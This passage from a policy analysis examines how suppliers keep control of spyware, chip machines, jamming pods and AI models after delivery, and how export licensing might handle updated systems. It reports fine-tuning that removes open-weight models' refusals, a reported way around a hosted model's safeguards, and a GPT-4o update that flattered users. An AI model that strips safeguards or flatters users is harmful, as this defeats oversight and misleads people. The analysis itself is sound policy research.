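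On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, provided Russia did the same, and Washington resumed aid and intelligence sharing that day. This appears to be the fastest change of conduct in any of these cases, but the pods can have had little to do with it. Ukraine had also lost American help in finding targets and faced the loss of air-defence missiles, and its president wanted to repair relations after a public quarrel with Trump at the White House on 28 February. Kyiv also gave up little by accepting if it expected Russia to refuse, which Russia in effect did.

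Afterwards Ukraine looked for aircraft from other suppliers. It already had a few French Mirage 2000s, whose electronic defences France maintains. In the autumn of 2025 it signed letters of intent for 100 to 150 Swedish Gripens and up to 100 French Rafales. The letters only state interest, and a country at war has many other reasons to want aircraft. The Gripen has an American engine, so the US government would still have some control over it.

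### Paragon's break with Italy

In the Italian case, a private supplier withheld its product because of how a customer was thought to be using it. Paragon is an Israeli company whose spyware, Graphite, can enter a phone and read its messages. On 31 January 2025, WhatsApp announced that someone had used Paragon's spyware against about 90 people, including journalists and activists. Several were Italian, among them Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, who helps run a charity that rescues migrants at sea. In early February, the press reported that Paragon had ended its contracts with Italian agencies.

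Paragon later said it had offered Italy a way to check whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato, and had ended the contracts when Italy declined. Italian officials said both sides had agreed to end the contracts, and that they couldn't let a foreign company look through their secret services' records. A parliamentary committee reported in June 2025 that the services had lawfully monitored Casarini, but it found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. A week later Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published evidence that Graphite had infected the phone of one of Cancellato's colleagues.

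Spyware quickly becomes less useful without its supplier because it depends on flaws in phones and apps. When Apple or WhatsApp fixes one, the customer needs the supplier to find another. Without updates, an Italian agency's copy of Graphite would probably have been of little use within months. But replacements were easy to find. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, identified 188 companies in 31 states that make tools for monitoring communications, about half of them in Europe. Not all of them sell spyware, but several Italian companies do.

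There is no public sign that Paragon's break with Italy changed how Italy uses spyware, and Paragon did not get an answer to its question about Cancellato. The break probably helped the company in the United States, where the government had put Paragon's $2 million contract with the immigration service on hold and let it go ahead later in 2025. A company hoping for American business had good reason to drop a customer accused of spying on journalists.

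The case also shows how hard it is to detect a breach of the terms. Paragon apparently couldn't inspect its customers' use of Graphite without their agreement, and news of the breach came from WhatsApp. A supplier that ran the spyware on its own computers could see whom its customers were targeting and stop the surveillance. Bromley and Maletta urge the EU to find out whether companies already offer spyware as a hosted service, and how member states regulate it.

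### ASML's machines in China

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. It is the only maker of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China. Chinese chipmakers rely on ASML's earlier machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. The more advanced of these have needed a Dutch export licence since September 2023. A year later, the Dutch government replaced the US government as the licensing authority for two slightly older models.

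The machines also depend on ASML after delivery. Lenses, light sources and moving stages drift out of alignment, parts wear out, and engineers correct for this partly with new software. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's permits to service machines in China lapse at the end of the year. American lawmakers were still trying to restrict servicing in late 2026, so it had not stopped altogether, whether or not those permits lapsed.

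Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, could remotely disable the extreme ultraviolet machines in Taiwan if China invaded. TSMC would be cooperating to deny its machines to an invader, so the report doesn't establish that ASML can disable the older machines in Chinese factories against their owners' wishes.

The MATCH Act, an American bill, would put much heavier pressure on Chinese chipmakers. The version described in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) would have barred ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, with up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Negotiators later softened it. Under the version described in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, and allied governments would have 150 days to align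 their controls with America's. By 4 December, the act was due to go into the annual defence bill, alongside the Chip Security Act.

A licence requirement gives officials more leverage than an outright ban. Under a ban, a Chinese chipmaker would have lost servicing however it behaved, as Huawei did with Android. With licences, officials can approve a factory that makes chips for washing machines and refuse one that supplies the army, which gives the first factory a reason to avoid dealing with the second. They can also stop servicing everywhere during an unrelated dispute, and after the design-software letters of 2025, Chinese companies will surely expect them to.

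The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act regardless of its details. It formally rejected the proposal in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It considers this kind of US control over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). When senators first moved to attach the bill to other legislation, Chow reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had told the United States to stop "hobbling Chinese companies".

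Chinese chipmakers bought so many machines ahead of new restrictions that China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. Stockpiling protects a factory against a ban on sales, but it makes a ban on servicing more harmful, because China now has many more machines that need ASML's engineers. Nobody yet knows how long the factories could keep the machines running without ASML. They have large numbers of skilled staff and can strip some machines for parts, so the decline would probably be uneven and take months or years.

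### How long a cut-off has to last

Simple arithmetic helps to explain why short cut-offs do little damage by themselves. Suppose that without updates a system loses a fixed share *d* of its original value each month, and that the cut-off lasts *T* months. The loss starts at zero and grows steadily to *d* × *T*, so it averages half of that. Over the whole period, the buyer loses the equivalent of

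*d* × *T*² ÷ 2

months of normal use. Say a jamming pod loses half its value in a month, which is very fast. A one-week cut-off, or a quarter of a month, then costs about half a day of use. Say design software loses 3% a month. Forty days without updates cost less than a day. But because *T* is squared, doubling the length of a cut-off quadruples the loss. A phone that also loses 3% of its value a month would lose almost nine months' worth of use over two years.

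The formula doesn't account for how much more half a day's protection matters to a pilot over Kharkiv than to a phone owner, or for the support and new orders a buyer loses immediately. It also doesn't fit hosted services or expiring licences, which stop all at once. But the arithmetic suggests that when a short cut-off does change a government's policy, it is mostly because the government fears a long one. Neither Ukraine nor China's chip industry had lost much capability through missing updates by the time their governments reached an agreement with Washington.

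| Case | Length of cut-off | Decay without the supplier | Substitutes | Retaliation | What the buyer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phones and networks | Since August 2020 | Slow | Few at first, good later | China announced a blacklist of "unreliable" foreign companies | Built its own operating system |
| Chip-design software | 40 days | Slow, faster for the newest chips | Partial | Rare earths, already restricted | Beijing eased rare-earth exports in exchange |
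| F-16 jamming pods | About a week, according to press reports | Fast | Few | None | Accepted a ceasefire proposal, mainly for other reasons |
| Paragon in Italy | No reported resumption | Fast | Many | None beyond a public dispute | Refused the check Paragon wanted |
| ASML servicing | Proposed | Probably months or years | Few | Protests so far | Stockpiled machines |

How quickly a system goes out of date is, by itself, a poor guide to what withholding updates will achieve. Spyware goes out of date very quickly, but Italy could buy more from another supplier. Huawei's phones aged slowly, which gave the company time to write an operating system. A supplier would have the most power over a buyer whose system goes out of date quickly and who can't get another, which describes Ukraine's position with its pods quite well.

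Buyers' ability to retaliate depended on what they could withhold in turn. China could withhold rare earths and got its software back in 40 days, while Ukraine had nothing comparable. This suggests that withholding updates works best on small, dependent customers such as the border guard, and worst on the large rivals that export controls mainly target. Allies can retaliate too. The Dutch government has so far only lobbied, but the United States needs its cooperation for the MATCH Act to work smoothly.

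A government that only wants to make a rival less capable may regard Huawei's lost years as a success, even though the company never changed its conduct. But the cut-off also limits the reach of the next one, because Huawei spent those years building a substitute that other Chinese companies can now use.

### Successes that nobody reports

All five cases are public because something went wrong or a government made an announcement. A buyer that complies because it wants future updates doesn't make the news, so the record could be heavily biased.

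Suppose a hundred border guard agencies are tempted to lend their drones to an army. Seventy decide against it because they would lose their updates, and thirty lend the drones. Suppliers find out about ten of the thirty and cut them off, and two of those ten then ask for their drones back. The prospect of losing updates has changed the conduct of 72 of the hundred buyers, but the public sees only ten cut-offs and two successes, and concludes that withholding updates works a fifth of the time.

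Sceptics can use the same example. If the seventy would have kept their drones at home anyway, the threat worked in two cases out of a hundred, and the public record would look identical. The record also omits the twenty border guards that nobody caught, and any supplier that learned of a breach but continued sending updates to keep the customer. Suppliers have little reason to disclose such cases, and buyers have little reason to admit that they were afraid.

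Better evidence would come from comparing similar customers, some with equipment that needs regular updates and some without, and counting how often each group's equipment ends up with unauthorized users. Licensing offices hold some of the necessary records. Suppliers may deliberately sell the update-dependent versions to the customers they trust least, which could skew the comparison. It would also miss cases like Paragon's, where the equipment stayed with the buyer and outsiders learned of the alleged misuse only because WhatsApp warned the people whose phones were targeted.

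## Who controls an AI model's abilities after delivery?

Locking a function or refusing an update gives a supplier power only over customers who can't unlock or update the system themselves. Few border guard agencies could write new software for a radar, but quite a few could retrain a vehicle-recognition model, or pay a local firm to do it, if they had the model's weights. How well software limits and withheld updates work on AI therefore depends largely on whether the customer has the weights.

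### Three ways of supplying a model

A developer can publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what the developer gives up by doing this. The developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what. It can supply filters that screen requests and answers, but users can easily switch them off. It also can't take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published a few months later, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

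The developer of an open model still decides whether to publish a better version. But withholding it is a poor way to put pressure on one customer, because the developer would have to withhold it from every other user too.

A developer can instead install the weights on one customer's own machines. Banks and armies like this because their data stays with them. Google has offered its Gemini models for customers' own data centres since 2025, including ones with no internet connection. The contract may forbid retraining, but the developer cannot easily check whether the customer complies. A customer that can read the weights can copy, retrain or leak them. The developer can prevent this by encrypting the weights so that only a protected part of the chip can use them, which lets the customer run the model but not change it. The developer can also make the decryption key expire.

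The model on the border guard's drone is also an installed model. If the company didn't encrypt it, anyone who finds a crashed drone may be able to copy it.

The supplier of a hosted service can improve, restrict or end it for one customer without affecting the others, and it can see what customers ask. Some suppliers let customers train a hosted model on their own data, but the supplier keeps the resulting model and can delete it.

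| | Published weights | Installed, readable weights | Installed, sealed weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can retrain it | Anyone | Customer and supplier | Supplier | Supplier, or the customer with its permission |
| Who can restrict it | Nobody, once it is out | Supplier, but only by contract | Supplier, through locks and new versions | Supplier, at any time |
| Who can withdraw it | Nobody | Supplier, if a court enforces the contract | Supplier, if the key expires | Supplier, within hours |
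| Who can see its use | Only the user | Only the customer | Only the customer, unless the software reports back | Supplier and customer |

### More training, better tools, more computing

Someone who holds a model's weights can improve it without the developer's help, most obviously by training it further. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, an American maker of programming software, did this with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor first trained the model on a large collection of text, mostly computer code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. To check that the first stage was worth the money, it gave a smaller open model small, medium or large amounts of code training, and found that more code training led to better results after the second stage. Moonshot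 didn't have to do any of this, and no export office in either country had an obvious reason to review it.

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI measured how much further training could add to the model's dangerous abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with good engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training techniques to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

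Scores rose substantially in biology. On average across four outside tests, the retrained model scored about the same as o3, a stronger model that OpenAI hosted, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese open model, with web access. It still fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The training barely helped with hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. No model, including o3, could break into any of the simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points.

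The researchers attributed the weak hacking result to general failings, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which OpenAI had already tried hard to train out. The biology gains came mostly because the retrained model answered questions it used to refuse and had learned to use a web browser better. This evidence suggests that further training adds most to abilities the developer left undeveloped, on purpose or for lack of interest. Recognising military vehicles from a drone is probably such an ability for a general vision model, so the border guard could expect a large gain from a modest amount of training.

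A customer can also add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, saves its notes and checks its work. This needs no access to the weights, so it works with sealed and hosted models too. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared harnesses on machine-learning tasks. Specialised ones gave weaker models an advantage, but a stronger model in a basic harness tended to close the gap. The suggested explanation is that developers now train their models to work with ordinary coding tools, which leaves less for the customer to add. A specialised harness therefore seems a less durable way to make up for an old model.

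Extra computing at the time of use may matter more, because it lets a model work on a problem for longer, try several approaches and correct itself. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the British government's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, with up to 12 models on seven sets of hard tasks. Testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens (fragments of words), but the institute allowed 10 to 1,000 times more than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, it allowed 5 million tokens instead of the usual 64,000 or so. It ran each task five times, and in most experiments it compared models that were told whether an answer was correct with models that weren't.

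Scores in mathematics, expert knowledge, command-line work and cybersecurity kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. Newer models generally gained more from the large budgets, so a test on a small budget increasingly understates what a model can do. A year earlier, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran gpt-oss many times on biology questions and took its most common answer, but the scores didn't improve. The institute used a different method, letting a model keep working on the same attempt, but the models had also got better at using the extra time.

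Extra computing at use can increase a model's abilities, which complicates any attempt to rate the model when it is sold. The abandoned American entry for model weights, 4E091, was based on the number of operations used in training, so it would have missed this extra computing. A customer with its own chips decides how much computing to use, whereas a hosted customer can buy only as much as the supplier will sell.

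### How well refusals survive

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Like the cap on the thermal camera, this is a limit set in software, and it is an especially weak one when someone has the model's weights. After retraining, gpt-oss refused almost none of the unsafe requests in OpenAI's tests and kept its general abilities. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

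Most people would not need OpenAI's engineers to get this result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and many of these are available to download. By the same reasoning that explained Nvidia's mining cap, this is about the worst case for a lock, because once one person breaks it, everyone else can copy the file.

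A developer can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that protection doesn't depend on the model refusing requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons before training, using less than 1% as much computing as the training itself. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. But they could use such material when it was supplied in a prompt, so giving them a search tool removes some of the protection. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

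Later evidence is less encouraging. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the experiment by measuring how many training steps each model needed to learn the missing material to a given level. The unfiltered model took 125 steps and the filtered one 150, but the unfiltered model took 225 after the researchers rescaled some of its weights. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from how quickly a particular set of weights responds to training, which an attacker could presumably change back. OpenAI had also cut several biology data sets by about half for gpt-oss, and saw no clear effect on its biology scores.

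Deleting knowledge after training would suit regulators best, because a developer could respond to a failed safety test without starting again. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested several methods, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. To succeed, a method had to work on a finished model, resist attempts to restore the removed skill, and leave other skills alone. None of the methods met all three requirements. According to the paper, nobody can make recovery impossible, since an attacker with enough computing power can always train a new model, and the aim is to make recovery expensive.

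Casper and colleagues judge that filtering training data works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for behaviours such as refusing requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering looks even less promising for vehicle recognition, since a model that can tell a lorry from a bus needs only a few more pictures to learn to recognise a launcher.

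### One model sold as two products

Limits on a model's abilities are much easier to enforce when the developer hosts the model. Since November 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, has sold one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can buy Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, automated safeguards detect risky requests in cybersecurity and biology and redirect many of them to older, less capable models, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Mythos answers more of these requests itself, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it.

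Fable and Mythos perform nearly the same on most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. For cybersecurity, it reports only Mythos's scores, which were 76.3% on one test and 89.6% on another.

This resembles selling a thermal camera in fast and slow versions, except that the customer never holds the hardware. Fable's users can try to word requests to get past the safeguards (a jailbreak), but they can't remove the safeguards or run the model elsewhere. Anthropic can also change what the safeguards block at any time. It revised the biology safeguards on an earlier Fable after they blocked too many harmless requests.

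This arrangement reduces customers' privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps what they send and receive for 30 days to check for misuse. It is preparing a version in which the monitoring software runs on records in the customer's own storage. If that works, a supplier could enforce its rules without keeping the customer's data. That would partly address the buyers' complaint that supplier control is a backdoor, although the supplier would still decide what counted as misuse.

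Vetting also gives a private company a job much like licensing. Anthropic extended one of its programmes for trusted users of these models to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It had to decide whom to trust in each country, as an export official would, but without the official's intelligence reports.

### The American order of June 2026

BIS's published opinions treated hosted software as outside export controls if the user received no copy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless applied export controls to hosted models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, earlier versions of the same two products, on 9 June. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

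According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the model's weights never left the country. One possible legal basis for the block is the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it to the foreigner's country, even if both parties are in the United States. It isn't settled whether using a hosted model counts as receiving technology under this rule. Reddie quotes a later letter in which the Commerce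 Secretary mentions deemed exports, so officials at least wanted to cover the possibility.

The order came in an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that, unlike licence decisions, such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was increasingly arriving in private letters instead of rules for everyone. His complaint is fair, because a customer in Lisbon could not have foreseen or prevented the order.

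Commerce let a set of American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had meanwhile trained a new safeguard, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. The regulator and the company found the flaw, fixed it and restored service worldwide in two and a half weeks, which is quick. They could not have done this if the weights had been published, because the old version would have stayed in circulation.

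But the order may have kept little from anyone. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer whose earlier model Cursor had built on. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and government testers' agreement that its safeguards were very strong doesn't corroborate it. Still, others can easily repeat the comparison, and it suggests that officials restricted a model for something its competitors would do anyway.

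*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes access as limited to vetted partners. The intervention was a request and did not single out foreigners. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies that stay out of the scheme now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

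Hosted services escape export control under the published rules, but officials can still restrict them in practice. The government could act within hours only because the supplier could act that quickly. For foreign buyers, the episode supports the charge that Washington can switch off a hosted service.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's drones are an unusual case because the customer has better data than the supplier. The AI on small attack drones mostly just keeps the chosen target in view and steers the drone over the last stretch when jamming cuts the pilot's link. The model has to be small enough to run on a cheap computer, so a team can retrain it quickly. It also goes out of date quickly, because the Russians change their vehicles' camouflage and add cages and netting. There is no reliable public figure for how often developers replace these models, but people in the industry usually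 talk of weeks or a few months.

Foreign companies supply some of Ukraine's drone technology. In July 2025 Auterion, an American and German company, announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance computers under a Pentagon contract. Ukrainian crews and manufacturers can fit such computers to their own drones. The supplier writes the core software, so it has some control over updates. But to keep the software useful, it needs current images of the battlefield, which Ukraine has.

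Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had gathered 2 million hours of footage from more than 15,000 crews. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine would let allies train AI models on its combat data. The state can therefore offer its suppliers footage in return for better models, and a supplier that withheld an update would risk losing access to the footage.

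Ukrainian crews record the video and the state decides who may use it, but a company that has trained a model on it may well keep the weights, depending on a contract that outsiders rarely see. Ukraine could refuse to give that company new footage, but it could not take back what the model had already learned. A developer that has published its weights has much the same problem.

A Ukrainian company could probably train a replacement for a withheld drone AI model in weeks, because it has the footage, the engineers and many open models to start from. The jamming pods on Ukraine's F-16s, by contrast, depended on American specialists for each new threat library.

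The border guard doesn't have 2 million hours of combat video, but it doesn't need them to recognise lorries. If it wants to improve its model with 20,000 of its own pictures, and a clerk takes 30 seconds to label each one, the labelling will take about 167 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. If the drone company refuses to send a new model for a year, the border guard can probably manage, provided it can read the weights or start again from an open model.

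### What a lag of a few months does to leverage

Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies by task. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that when the June controls ended, a Chinese model had just matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests.

A buyer that loses a hosted service can switch to an open model, so it loses only the difference between the two. Suppose that a model falls behind the best available by a share *d* of its value each month, and that open models lag by *L* months. A customer cut off for *T* months then loses the equivalent of

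*d* × *L* × *T*

months of normal use. With a lag of nine months and a loss of 3% a month, a two-year cut-off costs about six and a half months' worth of use. Without an open substitute, the customer would lose all 24.

A customer that holds the supplier's weights starts level with the best model and gradually falls behind. After nine months, open models have caught up with its copy and it can switch to one of them. Over two years it loses about 5.3 months' worth, compared with about 8.6 without open models. So open models take away most of the supplier's leverage in the hosted case, where the supplier would otherwise have the most control.

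The calculation assumes that the customer can switch immediately and afford to run the open model. The largest open models need expensive data-centre chips, so a government that controls chips can still make switching slow and costly. The calculation also assumes that a nine-month lag is a mild inconvenience. That is true for writing reports, but the newest model may be the only one that can find unknown flaws in an enemy's software. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting such flaws, and withholding access would hurt customers most where a model has this kind of advantage.

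Buyers that rely on open models also depend on developers who may stop publishing them. Moonshot or OpenAI could decide not to publish its next model, and buyers counting on a free replacement would fall further behind. But the weights they already have would keep working, and people like Cursor's engineers would go on improving them.

For a model as small as the one on the border guard's drone, the lag is probably close to zero, because a local firm can train one from freely available parts. The company's remaining advantage is that it sells drones to many customers. If they send it their pictures, it can train its model to recognise a new type of lorry seen in one country before the lorry turns up in another.

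## Ways to license a system that keeps changing

When officials license the border guard's drones, nobody has yet written most of the software the drones will run. A licensing office can deal with this in four main ways. It can approve a range of capabilities and require a new application when an update exceeds that range. It can rate the drone at the highest performance its hardware allows. It can let updates go ahead and require the company to report them. Or it can control only who uses the drone and for what, whatever its capabilities.

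### Approving a range of capabilities

Under a range licence, the company and the licensing office would agree in advance on how capable the drone may become. The licence might let the model recognise cars, lorries, buses and ambulances, label up to 90% of them correctly from two kilometres away, and work with a camera that films at up to 9 frames a second. Before each release, the company would run the new version on an agreed set of test pictures. If the scores stayed within the range, it could send the update the same day. If the new version could also recognise air-defence launchers, the company would have to apply again.

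This would settle how to treat the patch that helps the model in rain, because the licence would set a baseline, which present rules lack. If the patched model labelled 85% of vehicles correctly in a downpour, officials could compare that figure with the baseline without deciding whether the patch is a repair or an improvement.

The company would want a wide range so that it seldom had to apply again. But officials would have to assume that the border guard will eventually get everything within the range, so a wider range makes a refusal more likely. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a similar choice under the EU's AI Act, where a supplier that defines its first assessment broadly leaves less to reassess later.

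The range licence is weakest where the customer holds readable weights, because the border guard could then train the model to recognise launchers without the seller's help. Officials could allow for this by testing what the model can do after a fixed amount of further training, say 2,000 labelled pictures and a day on a good computer. OpenAI did something similar, on a much larger scale, before it published gpt-oss. But many ordinary vision models would probably fail such a test, and refusing to license them would achieve little when the border guard can download one just as good.

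The company would pay for the tests, and the licensing office would need engineers who could tell a good test from a bad one. The border guard would wait longer for the first licence but less time for most updates.

### How American regulators approve changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, already uses something close to a range licence. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits AI badly because manufacturers want to retrain their models often, so US law lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device.

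The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one against pass marks fixed in advance, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without another application. The agency kept this structure when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

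The FDA wants plans to be narrow, with a small number of specific, testable changes that keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer might plan to retrain on new patient data of the same kind, or to accept images from another make of scanner. If a new version fails its test and the problem can't be resolved, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. Significant changes outside the plan probably need a new application, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having its devices seized.

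Manufacturers also compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent one. Export officials would benefit from doing the same. Suppose an update needed no new licence if it improved the drone's recognition by less than 3 percentage points over the previous version. A model that started at 70% and gained 2 points a quarter would reach 86% in two years without a new licence. If officials also compared each version with the original, the second update would need one.

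The FDA's pass marks are minimums, though, and an export licence needs maximums. A medical manufacturer wants its device to score well, but an exporter near the limit would want a slightly lower score, and it is much easier to make a model do badly on a test than well. Hospitals have reason to complain about a device that strays from its plan, whereas a border guard whose drones have become better than the licence allows probably won't report it. An export office would therefore need test pictures that the company had never seen, and would have to run some of the tests itself.

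### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Suppliers must show through a conformity assessment that such a system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after sale that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

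The EU requires a new assessment after a substantial change to a system, even if the same customer keeps using it (European Commission, *Article 43*). Export law has no equivalent rule because it depends on a transfer. Like the FDA, the EU makes an exception for planned changes. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the supplier described in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

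The Act also makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider, with responsibility for it. If the Act governed the border guard and its vehicle model were high-risk, the border guard would have to do the new assessment when it retrained the model for a new purpose. But the Act mainly covers systems supplied in the EU. It also excludes those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk duties don't apply until late 2027 or 2028, so nobody yet knows how well the test works in practice.

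CERRE's examples suggest that it will be hard to judge whether a change is substantial. An employer might retrain a recruitment tool on the past year's applications, a seemingly routine update that could change how the tool treats different groups of people. A supplier might replace the general-purpose model inside a product with a newer one. Whether either change counts as substantial depends largely on whether it was anticipated in the first assessment. CERRE wants regulators to publish criteria and lists of examples, and to consider changes to a system's safeguards and connected tools as well as to its model. Considering safeguards would matter for the drone, because the company might sell a model that can already recognise launchers, with a filter that hides those results, and then remove the filter without touching the model.

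In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers, and some of them rely on the others' results. One supplier makes a planned and proper update to its risk scores, and the systems that use those scores then perform worse. The equivalent for the border guard would be an update from another supplier that locates each vehicle to within 5 metres instead of 50. That update and the drone company's model could together guide artillery, though neither supplier has gone beyond its own licence.

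The European Commission's draft guidance on a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, contains a test that would suit export control better than the distinction between fixes and upgrades. As CERRE describes it, officials ask whether an update creates risks that are new or greater than the original risk assessment anticipated. A licensing officer could ask whether an update makes possible a misuse that nobody considered when granting the licence. Officials would have to list in the licence the misuses they had considered.

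### What works without access to the user

An export office usually can't inspect the border guard's drones, because they belong to a foreign government, but it can inspect the drone company. Much of the FDA's system for medical devices also depends on the manufacturer, which produces the evidence for each planned change and keeps it in its own files instead of sending it to the FDA. The EU likewise lets suppliers of most kinds of high-risk AI do the conformity assessment themselves. Export licensing could therefore also use plans, tests, version numbers and audits of the supplier.

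Export licensing can't rely on rules that bind the user, because a licensing office in Paris can't order a foreign border agency to reassess a model the agency has retrained. At most, the office can forbid the company to send the next update until the agency declares what it has changed, which is a weak threat if the agency no longer needs the company's models.

A rule in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, would be counterproductive in export licensing. It requires the original supplier to give a new provider technical documents, a list of known weaknesses and access for testing. This makes sense within the EU, where the aim is a safe product. But an exporter that did the same for a foreign customer could be exporting controlled technology, and would be showing the customer how to exceed the licence.

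### Rating by what the hardware allows

The MTCR already comes close to this for a drone's range. If officials rated everything this way, they would treat the border guard's camera as a fast one from the day of sale and would not need to review the key that unlocks its higher speed.

Customers who only want the slow version would bear much of the burden. Suppose a manufacturer sells the locked camera to 150 customers a year and the fast one to ten. Rating by hardware could raise the number of applications from ten to 160, mostly for customers who use the camera to find roof leaks. The licensing office would have to read them all, and the manufacturer might lose some of those customers to a foreign competitor.

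Hardware ratings also don't work for recognition. A drone's computer determines how large a model it can run, but not what the model has learned to recognise. Almost any drone with a good camera and a small computer could look for launchers, so officials would have to treat nearly all of them as military or leave recognition out of the rating. Hardware ratings don't make sense for a hosted model either, because the company can always add more computers.

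### Reporting updates

Under a reporting duty, the company would record each version's fingerprint, its date, the customers who received it, what changed and how it scored. American medical device manufacturers must keep their records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years. The drone company could do the same and send the licensing office a monthly summary. Some American exporters of encryption already report twice a year. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 chip rule exempts some American-owned buyers only if the company exporting or transferring the chips files reports. This puts the duty on a company that BIS is more likely to be able to audit.

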